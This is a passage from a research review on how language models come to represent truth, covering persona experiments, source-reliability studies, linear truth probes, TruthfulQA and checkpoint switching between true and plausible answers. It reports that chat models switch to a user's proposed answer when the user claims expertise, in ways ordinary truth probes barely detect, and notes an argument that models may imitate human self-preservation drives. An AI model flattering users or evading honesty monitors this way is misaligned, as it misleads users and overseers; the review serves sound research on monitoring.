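| false answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The gain also appeared when the fine-tuning left out a whole category, such as misconceptions or specialised fields like law and nutrition. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, and 20 examples in the prompt raised truthfulness substantially without any fine-tuning. The examples more likely selected a way of answering that Alpaca already had, since so few could hardly have taught it the relevant facts.

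However, many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so a model can score well by learning to say no. The last column of the table shows a check for this, using 83 questions from another collection. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the score on those questions by only five points, with a margin of error of more than ten on each figure. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by much more than the margins. Outside TruthfulQA, then, there is better evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less truthful across subjects than that it can make one more truthful. Since the same number of examples moved Alpaca in either direction, the experiment supports the view that the model has an internal distinction between truthful and untruthful answering, with no built-in lean toward truthful answers.

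### An invented arithmetic

Experiments on a finished model cannot show where the distinction came from. Joshi and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on equations that each began with the name of an invented author. They gave every operator two possible meanings and chose one at random to be true. If the true meaning of "op" was addition and the false one subtraction, the true answer to 3 op 2 was 5 and the false answer was 1. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful authors used it at most 20% of the time.

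In one version, two authors were truthful on all operators and two were untruthful on all of them. In the other, each author was truthful on a different set of operators, so an author's truthfulness on one operator did little to predict their truthfulness on the others. The researchers trained probes on half the operators to predict whether the network would answer truthfully, then tested them on the other half. The probes did much better, and gave less erratic results, when there was a consistent group of truthful authors.

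A further experiment tested whether the network would extend an author's reliability to a new subject. Authors A, B and C wrote about four operators. Author G wrote about only three and was right about all of them. "True" and "false" in the table show which meaning each author mostly used:

| Operator | A, with persona | B, with persona | C, with persona | A, no persona | B, no persona | C, no persona | G, in both versions |
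|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | false | false | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | false | true | false | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | false | true | true | not in training |

When the data contained a truthful persona, the network used the true meaning of operator 4 when writing as G. It used the false meaning when writing as D, another new author, who had been wrong about the first three operators. Without the persona, it tended to use the false meaning for G, the most reliable author in the data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this error to A, who agrees with G on operators 1 and 2 but is wrong about operator 4.

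Whether reliability carries over to a new subject therefore depends on which beliefs authors share in the training text. Joshi and colleagues picked the true meanings at random, so truth had no advantage in their experiment beyond the authors who shared it. Authors who share the same errors form a persona just as readily, as the untruthful ones did. Real text is harder to learn from because it rarely names its author in a single token. It may also be easier in that true answers might be simpler to model than false ones, whereas the experiment made the two equally difficult.

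### When style gives the author away

The hypothesis predicts that pre-training will separate true from false claims well in subjects where reliable authors write in a recognisable way, and poorly where cranks and experts sound alike. It should also fail where people who are reliable on most matters share a prejudice. The probe results hint at this, since they were better for economics than for stereotypes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that there may be many small clusters of truthful authors rather than one large one. They did not measure how distinctive the reliable authors in each subject are, so the prediction remains untested.

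There is better evidence that style affects which claims a model adopts. *Formality is Favored* fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of the same people, with each version written in its own style and appearing in five texts. The model then gave the newspaper-style version more probability than the social-media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and more than the novel-style version in 63.9%. It favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 59.5%. Because the two versions were equally common, a model with no preference would favour each one 50% of the time. The preference for newspapers over novels held when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, and the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family of open models.

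These preferences must have come from pre-training, and the proposed cause is that newspapers agree with the rest of the corpus more often than novels do. To test this, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favour the better-supported group, even on new people about whom it had no other evidence. It did so even when the groups could be told apart only by whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. The original preference reversed when nine neutral texts supported the novel-style version of a life for every one that supported the newspaper version.

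The preference therefore follows agreement with other text, so a source that repeats a common misconception will look reliable too.

### Learning more from a source that was right before

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's past reliability changes what a model learns from new text, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Separate "definitions" stated which person an alias stood for, and each began with one of two random six-character tags, which represented its source. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the training questions, while definitions with the other never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as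 Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

In a second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. Because all the definitions were correct and there were no questions, treating the tags differently did not reduce the training loss. Afterwards, the model still answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because earlier training changed how much the model learned from later text.

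The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size and as the tags became more reliable. When the tags were reliable in 95% of cases, the model relied on them more than on the evidence, and adopted wrong definitions from the reputable source more than right ones from the disreputable source.

When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, however, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers cannot explain why. When they mixed the two stages together, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. In the two-stage version, the model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source.

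The mechanism is also uncertain. Learning a definition with the reliable tag may also teach the model to use it, since the parameter updates from these definitions were closer in direction to the updates that improve answers about the same alias. Larger training batches weakened the effect, as this account predicts, but they also made the model worse at everything else. Another possibility is that the model recalls a definition's source when it answers, but probes could not recover the tag from the model's activations on a question, which is evidence against this. If the model instead discounts unreliable definitions as it learns them, something similar could happen in pre-training. A small network trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of the effect, but nobody has shown it with the kind of text that real models learn from.

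### Labels on the documents

Developers could help models learn about sources by starting each training document with its web address or another label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who put a fixed string in front of useful documents and found that the model then answered questions about those documents better. Whether a document counted as useful depended on how many documents covered its subject, not on whether sources agreed. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of whether models can tell trustworthy documents from untrustworthy ones, mentions several models pre-trained with web addresses or document identifiers. It describes them as small proofs of concept but expects that more capable models trained this way would learn to judge sources. That expectation is reasonable, but the experiments in which a label changed which of two conflicting claims a model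 adopted used fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

Current models respond to source labels in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products, and measured how far attributing each claim to an invented source shifted the models' answers. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured sources with more followers or a larger circulation. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, so repetition can sway a model even when sources are explicitly labelled. All 13 models had gone through post-training, which may have produced some of this ranking of sources.

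A model that accepts any claim in its prompt can appear to judge sources well, because it scores well whenever the prompt happens to be right. To detect this, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varying a source's date and provenance while keeping the candidate answers the same, and counting the cases where the model changes its answer without good reason.

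### "Someone said this" and "this is so"

Critics of relying on pre-training point out that a text predictor, asked whether a claim is true, predicts what someone would write after that question. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, LawZero, take this view in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They also argue that training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for people's approval makes the problem worse.

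One proposal is to change the data so that the predictor never has to treat a claim as a fact. A preprocessing step would turn every document into two kinds of records. It would record direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as a claim made by a particular source, with the venue and date. One of the proposal's examples is the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the FAQ did state this. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate yes/no variable that the predictor has to infer.

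The target for training is the probability that a statement y is true given a context x and all n records in the dataset D_n:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The prior, P_0, gives the probabilities before any data and favours causal models with short descriptions. Whenever the predictor explains why a source claimed something, the possible explanations must include that the claim is true. This gives it practice at judging truth even in subjects where it has few verified facts. Users would then ask whether a statement is true, rather than what anyone would say about it. The predictor is "disinterested" in the sense that training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers.

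Bengio and colleagues expect the inferred facts to be accurate because one fact can explain many statements. If a compound is toxic, its toxicity explains what chemists, doctors and factory inspectors write about it in several languages, whereas a predictor that modelled only statements would have to account for each one separately. Facts also constrain one another, since a compound cannot be both toxic and harmless at the same dose, even though it can be true that one person called it toxic and another called it harmless.

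This argument resembles the compression hypothesis and has a similar weakness. Krestnikov's networks mostly showed no preference for the truth over a coherent false rule, and a widespread misconception can also explain many statements, because people repeat what they have heard. The proposed predictor's data would include measurements and details of each source, which would give it some protection that those networks lacked. Krestnikov's weak result on errors that conflict with other areas of mathematics suggests that such constraints might help. But Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they specify what the preprocessing must achieve without giving a complete algorithm. They present the accuracy of the inferred facts as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing the predictor's answers to questions about a fact with its answers to questions about what someone said. Even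 an honest predictor could be wrong where the data were poor.

The persona results suggest that ordinary pre-training can teach a model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. A model that imitates many authors has to represent how they differ, and if the reliable ones resemble each other, one of those differences correlates with truth. About 160 TruthfulQA questions with true answers were enough to bring out this difference in Alpaca, without rewriting the pre-training data.

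That reply works only where reliable authors have written the right answer. Joshi and colleagues accept that, if their hypothesis is right, a model could not generalise to contexts in which it had never seen a truthful statement. A model writing in a reliable persona would also repeat the errors that reliable authors share. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a model trained on the text of that period would give the same answer when writing as a careful physician. The predictor that LawZero proposes would treat the doctors' view as a claim to explain, along with biopsy reports that described bacteria in the stomach. Nobody has yet built one to test whether it would reach the right conclusion.

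## How models represent truth internally, and whether it carries across subjects

As a language model reads, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. If pre-training teaches a model to distinguish true claims from false ones, the difference should appear in the activations even when the model then writes something false. Researchers use probes to look for this difference.

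### Reading truth from activations

To build a truth probe, researchers take statements whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the final token, because that position can draw on the whole sentence. Then they fit a linear classifier:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

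Here h holds the activations for one statement, μ is their average over the training statements, and w is a list of weights that the probe learns. In the space of activations, w points from false statements toward true ones, so researchers call it a truth direction. They test it on statements that were not used in training. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups but ranks false statements above true ones.

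Base models already contain such directions. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models, using pairs of short statements that differ only in the answer. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false one that ends in "United States Marine Corps". With a million labels, a probe that read every layer had an error (1 − AUROC) of 0.18 on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 0.056 on one with 72 billion. Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. To get halfway from guessing to its best score, the probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest.

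A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never state it or even use it. Pre-training fits the model's output layer to predict the next token, so that layer may rely on directions other than w, which researchers fit to truth labels.

The score also depends on how much the wording gives away. If the false statements in a test set contain unusual names, a classifier that sees only the words will do well too. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already reach, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

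$$\text{share of headroom}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

A score of 0.6 covers a quarter of the range between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, but five sixths of the range between a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, against a floor computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

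### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

The persona hypothesis attributes a truth direction to the style that reliable authors share. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a cause that doesn't require differences in style. They suppose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict that more will follow.

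Some evidence for this comes from real text. Annotators marked about 2% of the events in 2,913 news articles as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. This evidence is indirect, because the annotators marked whether each event happened. An accurate report that a strike did not go ahead therefore also counts as false.

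To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Each training sequence contains two subject–attribute pairs, x y x′ y′, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and adjust its prediction for the second. With a large number of attributes, this lowers its average loss on the second attribute by

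$$-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The saving is 0.69 when half the sequences are true but only 0.056 when 99% are true, so the incentive is weak where falsehoods are rare.

The simplest network that learns this has one layer, and one can follow how it checks a pair. When it reads a subject, it adds the attribute it has memorised for that subject and subtracts the subject itself. When it reads an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute. Together, the two contributions are

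$$v(x,y)=\big(a\,e_{s(y)}-b\,e_x\big)+\big(c\,u_{g(x)}-d\,u_y\big)$$

Here g(x) is the correct attribute of x, s(y) is the subject that y belongs to, the vectors e and u represent input and output tokens, and the four weights a, b, c and d are positive. If y is correct, then g(x) is y and s(y) is x, so the terms cancel in pairs. With all four weights at 1, a true pair gives the zero vector and a false pair gives a vector of length 2. The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length. This shrinks them less after a true pair, so the network's prediction of the second attribute is sharper. The rescaling also makes true and false pairs linearly separable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear classifier could separate them in this network without the rescaling.

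They then trained a fuller version, in which the network learned all its parameters, on data where 99% of the sequences were true. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability of nearly 1 even in false sequences. Truth became linearly readable quite abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false pair.

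The truth direction in this network helps it predict falsehoods. Like personas, it doesn't make the true answer more probable overall. In this invented world, "true" just means the attribute that usually follows a given subject, so the network has learned to tell common pairings from uncommon ones.

Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two stages. Each of these models learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so they provide no evidence about transfer between subjects.

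Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on statements about which language a person speaks. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy at all the middle and late layers. The correct answer was about 4.6 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones, multiplied the difference by three and added it to every token's activations at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences, which suggests that the model makes some use of this difference.

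The mechanism in real models may be different. Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept and say it is probably not the only way a truth direction can form. In Pythia-6.9B, they found no sign that rescaling creates the separation, which built up gradually over many layers.

### When truth becomes readable during pre-training

An early study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), trained probes on 360 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training). On TruthfulQA, the probes' accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated.

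Ravfogel and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B in more detail. They gave each checkpoint a final statement to complete after a run of statements that were either all true or all false. A probe had to tell from the activations which kind of context it was. They also measured how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones, as a difference in entropy:

| Training step | Final fact completed correctly | Added uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
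|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Most of the probe's improvement came in the first 20,000 steps, while the model was still learning the facts, so the stages overlap far more than in the invented world. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. The added uncertainty kept growing after the probe had nearly levelled off, so the model's predictions were still becoming more sensitive to false context.

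### Does one direction serve many subjects?

Developers can't fit a probe directly on a subject that has no answer key. They could fit one on capital cities or sums, where labels are easy to get, and apply it to the harder subject, but this works only if the truth direction is the same in both.

Early results suggested that probes for truth can work across subjects. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements from several subjects and accurately classified statements from a subject left out of training, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). Probes trained on affirmative sentences often failed on sentences with "not", but Bürger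 and co-authors traced this to a mixture of two directions, one that separates true from false in both kinds of sentence and another that reverses when the sentence is negative.

Poulis and colleagues followed these two directions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 on. On negated sentences, it scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 and did well only from the middle layers on. This is what one would expect if the early layers represent only whether a city and a country belong together.

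The broadest evidence for a shared direction comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and everyday ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The ethical examples were uncontroversial, such as telling a jury the correct information, so the result provides little evidence about disputed moral questions.

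Azizian and colleagues found much less transfer. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether its answers were correct. Probes carried over among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not well to or from biology or mathematics. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even lower similarities in five models, with no pair of directions from general science questions, biology and TruthfulQA above 0.31. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on three other datasets and worse than guessing on a fourth, HaluEval.

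At the other extreme, *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between geography, science and history. But it used only 12 facts per subject and one small model. Its probe separated honest answers from lies, which may be easier because the model is doing something different in each case.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| definitions | facts about the world | 0.99 | Ying and colleagues |
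| one-step arithmetic | locations of cities | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| two-step arithmetic | three-step arithmetic | below 0.65 | Poulis and colleagues |
| counting cities in a list of two | counting cities in a list of five | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | science, common sense and fact-checking | 0.39–0.66 | *The Confidence Manifold* |
| TruthfulQA | HaluEval | 0.18–0.47 | *The Confidence Manifold* |
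| lies about geography | lies about science or history | 1.00 | *Rift* |

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Ying and colleagues mostly used statements the model had not written, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers. A probe on a model's own answers could be detecting the model's confidence or the question's difficulty, and the signs of difficulty may differ between biology and arithmetic questions.

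Cosine similarity also exaggerates the differences. The activations in the model that Ying and colleagues studied have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. Two probes can disagree in all the other dimensions without classifying any statement differently, yet those disagreements pull the cosine toward 0. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

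$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Probe directions at right angles are therefore weak evidence that models represent truth differently in different subjects. Low transfer scores are better evidence, and several of these studies found them.

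The number of steps needed to check a statement may matter more than its subject. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on single sums classified statements about cities very well, but the same kind of probe did badly on longer sums. Probes for simple city facts also failed when the statement required counting through a longer list. A probe trained directly on lists of five cities reached 0.82, so the model did represent some of the information that the simpler probes failed to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which could explain part of the drop.

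Training a probe on several subjects together might improve transfer, but the results depend on whether the target subject is included. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, and it did well on every one. Azizian and colleagues trained on every dataset except the target, and performance fell substantially. When they included the target, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the target alone. However, Ying and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks, so six datasets may be too few. Only the results that leave out the target are relevant to a subject without an answer key, and those results are mixed.

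### Why probes and answers disagree

A probe can pick the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked this through the pre-training of Pythia-1.4B, on a task where the model chose among six labels in its prompt. The number of wrong answers for which a probe ranked the correct label first rose from 75 to 225, even though the model made fewer errors overall. In 147 of those 225 cases, the model gave the correct label a probability below one in six. The comparison between checkpoints is rough because the experimenters chose the probe's layer separately at each one. The task also tested labels in the prompt, not facts about the world.

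One cause of such disagreement is that the model has to predict text that may be false. In Llama-3-8B, false sentences in the prompt made the correct answer less likely, even though the model's internal representations separated true statements from false ones well. Pre-training rewards this behaviour, since false statements may well be followed by more false statements. Probe accuracy also shows signs of this. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that it peaks in the middle layers, and Ying and colleagues found that it falls more sharply in the late layers of base models than in those of chat models. A plausible reason is that the late layers of a base model prepare the prediction of the next token, which depends on more than whether a statement is true.

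A probe may also find a direction that the model does not use. Ying and colleagues tested this by adding different truth directions to the activations of Llama-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most directions that worked for only one subject increased the correct answer's lead over a wrong one, while the direction that worked for all subjects reduced it. A direction that works for many subjects might therefore be good for monitoring a model but poor for making it more truthful. However, the effects were small, and almost absent where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer.

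Post-training can add to the disagreement. Ying and colleagues asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They collected cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely detected these switches in the chat models, with AUROCs of 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They reached 0.74 in the corresponding base models. A probe trained on the switches themselves detected them almost perfectly in the larger chat model, so that model still contained the information. Post-training seems to have moved it away from the direction that separates true from false in ordinary statements.

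### True, believed or merely plausible

Critics object that a probe may detect what is likely or commonly believed rather than what is true, because true statements are usually both. Even Wu and Wei's matched pairs have this problem. Both versions of a statement are plausible, but text that mentions Bruce Darnell presumably connects him with the Army more often than with the Marines.

One way to separate these possibilities is to test cases in which the model is mistaken. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) collected answers whose actual correctness conflicted with the model's own judgement of them. Truth directions fitted to questions about mathematics and films scored between 0.21 and 0.49 on actual correctness in all 16 tests on other subjects, and 11 scores were reliably below chance. Because correctness and the model's judgement are always opposite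 for these answers, a score below 0.5 means that the direction followed the judgement more closely than the facts. Such a probe could help to check a model's honesty, but it would miss errors that the model believes.

In another test, Ying and colleagues asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so that only false statements complied with the request. A probe that tracked literal truth alone would have scored near 0 on compliance, and one that tracked compliance alone near 1. Existing probes scored about 0.55, so they seem to mix the two or to track neither well.

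Historical beliefs allow a more direct comparison between what is true and what people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false even by the standards of that era. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents "people believed this" separately from "this is true". But Ying and colleagues found that probes at right angles by the ordinary cosine can still classify statements the same way. The role-playing paper also acknowledges that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

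The results on fiction support the objection. Probes trained on facts about the world also correctly classified statements such as "Peter Pan can fly", which is true only in the story, so the shared direction cannot track only facts about the world. It may track whether a statement agrees with the texts on its subject, which are the only basis for judging claims about Peter Pan. If so, a probe would also mark a false claim about medicine or history as true if nearly all the texts repeat it.

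## When a false answer sounds true

Common misconceptions are the hardest case for a model trained to predict text. They are coherent errors, like the false rules that Krestnikov's networks usually did not penalise. People who think frogs are reptiles all make the same mistake, so the false claim can appear in text more often than the true one. It also sounds right, because frogs look a little like lizards and "Frogs are reptiles" has the same form as many true sentences about animals. Zoologists know the claim is false, but they seldom write that frogs are not reptiles.

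Other facts in the training text may still favour the truth. For example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, although that sounds false. Mercury orbits the Sun in about 88 Earth days, and about 176 Earth days pass between one sunrise and the next. A model that has learned both numbers could work out that the day is longer, if it uses them instead of relying on how days and years usually compare. Misconceptions therefore test whether a model learns more from pre-training than what sounds plausible.

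### A test made of misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model might state a falsehood. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812, although the product is 152,643. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text, and a better model should make fewer such mistakes. GPT-3 also said that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood, a false answer with a high probability in the training text. A model that predicts its training text better should produce more of these.

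To test this, they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on GPT-3 first.

An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "No comment" met that standard, Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative. One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, 94% of them truthfully. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of questions truthfully. 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt greatly affected truthfulness but had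 no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative, so the prompt encouraging truthful answers seems mainly to have made GPT-3 avoid committing to an answer more often.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Small models did better partly because their answers contained little information. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers, so evasive answers could not raise a model's score. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

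The selection of questions might have caused these results, because dropping the questions that the largest GPT-3 got right lowers its score more than it lowers the scores of smaller models. This alone could make GPT-3 appear to get worse with size. Lin and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against this explanation. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, although nobody had used them to select questions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. And paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. Odd wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although they concede that the questions might exploit some other weakness related to their meaning.

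Lin and colleagues later added results for four newer systems, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human feedback. All four did better than the earlier models but remained far below the human score. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on true answers also helped Alpaca. Because much of this improvement came from post-training, it does not show that larger base models stopped repeating misconceptions. High scores from current models would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public since 2021. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, built a set of factual claims from TruthfulQA's reference answers and warn that 66 are verbatim copies that models may have seen in training.

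### Surprising truths and plausible falsehoods

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the competition between truth and plausibility during pre-training. The researchers studied OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion, whose developers have published their training data and many intermediate checkpoints. They left out later training stages that used different data to keep the checkpoints comparable.

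Each prompt began with obvious claims labelled true or false. For example, "The Renaissance began in Japan" was labelled false, and "The heart pumps blood through the circulatory system" was labelled true. The model then had to label a claim that was not obvious. One test set had 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, each preceded by eight labelled examples. The other had 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", each preceded by 100 labelled examples. The researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly, so failing to follow the format could not lower a model's score.

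Like the nurse's labels, the labelled examples fit two rules, "say what is true" and "say what sounds true". These examples are in the prompt, though, and do not change the model's weights, so the test measures which rule pre-training has made the model more likely to apply.

In both model families, checkpoints switched back and forth during pre-training between favoring true answers and favoring plausible ones, which Wen and colleagues call "mode-hopping". More pre-training did not steadily improve the models' ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true.

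A good score on one test set is weak evidence that a checkpoint can tell true statements from false ones. One set contains only surprising truths and the other only misconceptions, so a checkpoint that became more likely to answer "True" to any statement would improve on the first set and get worse on the second. Good scores on both sets are much stronger evidence.

### How sudden the switches are

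A simpler test from the same study shows how fast a model can change. The prompt contains 32 arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, beginning with 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189. The next problem, such as 68 − 62, breaks the sequence. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, while one that adds one to the previous answer gives 33.

OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval is about 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text the model had processed by then.

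Wen and colleagues found similar switches on puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The researchers wrote 200 variants each of this puzzle and two others. The smaller OLMo 3 mostly gave the intuitive wrong answer on two of the three puzzles throughout pre-training. After enough training, the larger one switched between the intuitive answer and the correct one.

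Measuring a bias toward truth at a single checkpoint could therefore be misleading. Two researchers who tested the same model at checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart might reach opposite conclusions about the effect of pre-training.

### Is the switching real?

Wen and colleagues considered three ways the switches might be an artefact. One was that the models' scores fluctuated on every test, which would make the switches ordinary noise. But performance was stable throughout pre-training on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematical word problems and general knowledge.

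Accuracy might also exaggerate small changes. It counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can jump when a probability moves from just below half to just above it. The researchers therefore plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the swings remained.

The third possibility was that the optimiser overshoots at each step, so that a model's behaviour depends on exactly when someone saves it. Training a checkpoint of the larger OLMo 3 for one more step on randomly chosen pre-training text barely changed its answers, even at a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for a model of this size. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

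These controls are good evidence that the saved checkpoints behave differently, but weaker evidence that a model loses and regains an ability. On an ordinary question, every cue points to the same answer, so a small internal change cannot reverse it. These tests set two strong cues against each other. If the cues are nearly balanced, a modest change could reverse the answers to a whole set of similar questions at once without changing the model's ability to do arithmetic or recall facts. The study also followed only one training run of each model, so it cannot show whether a second run would switch at the same points.

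### What might cause it

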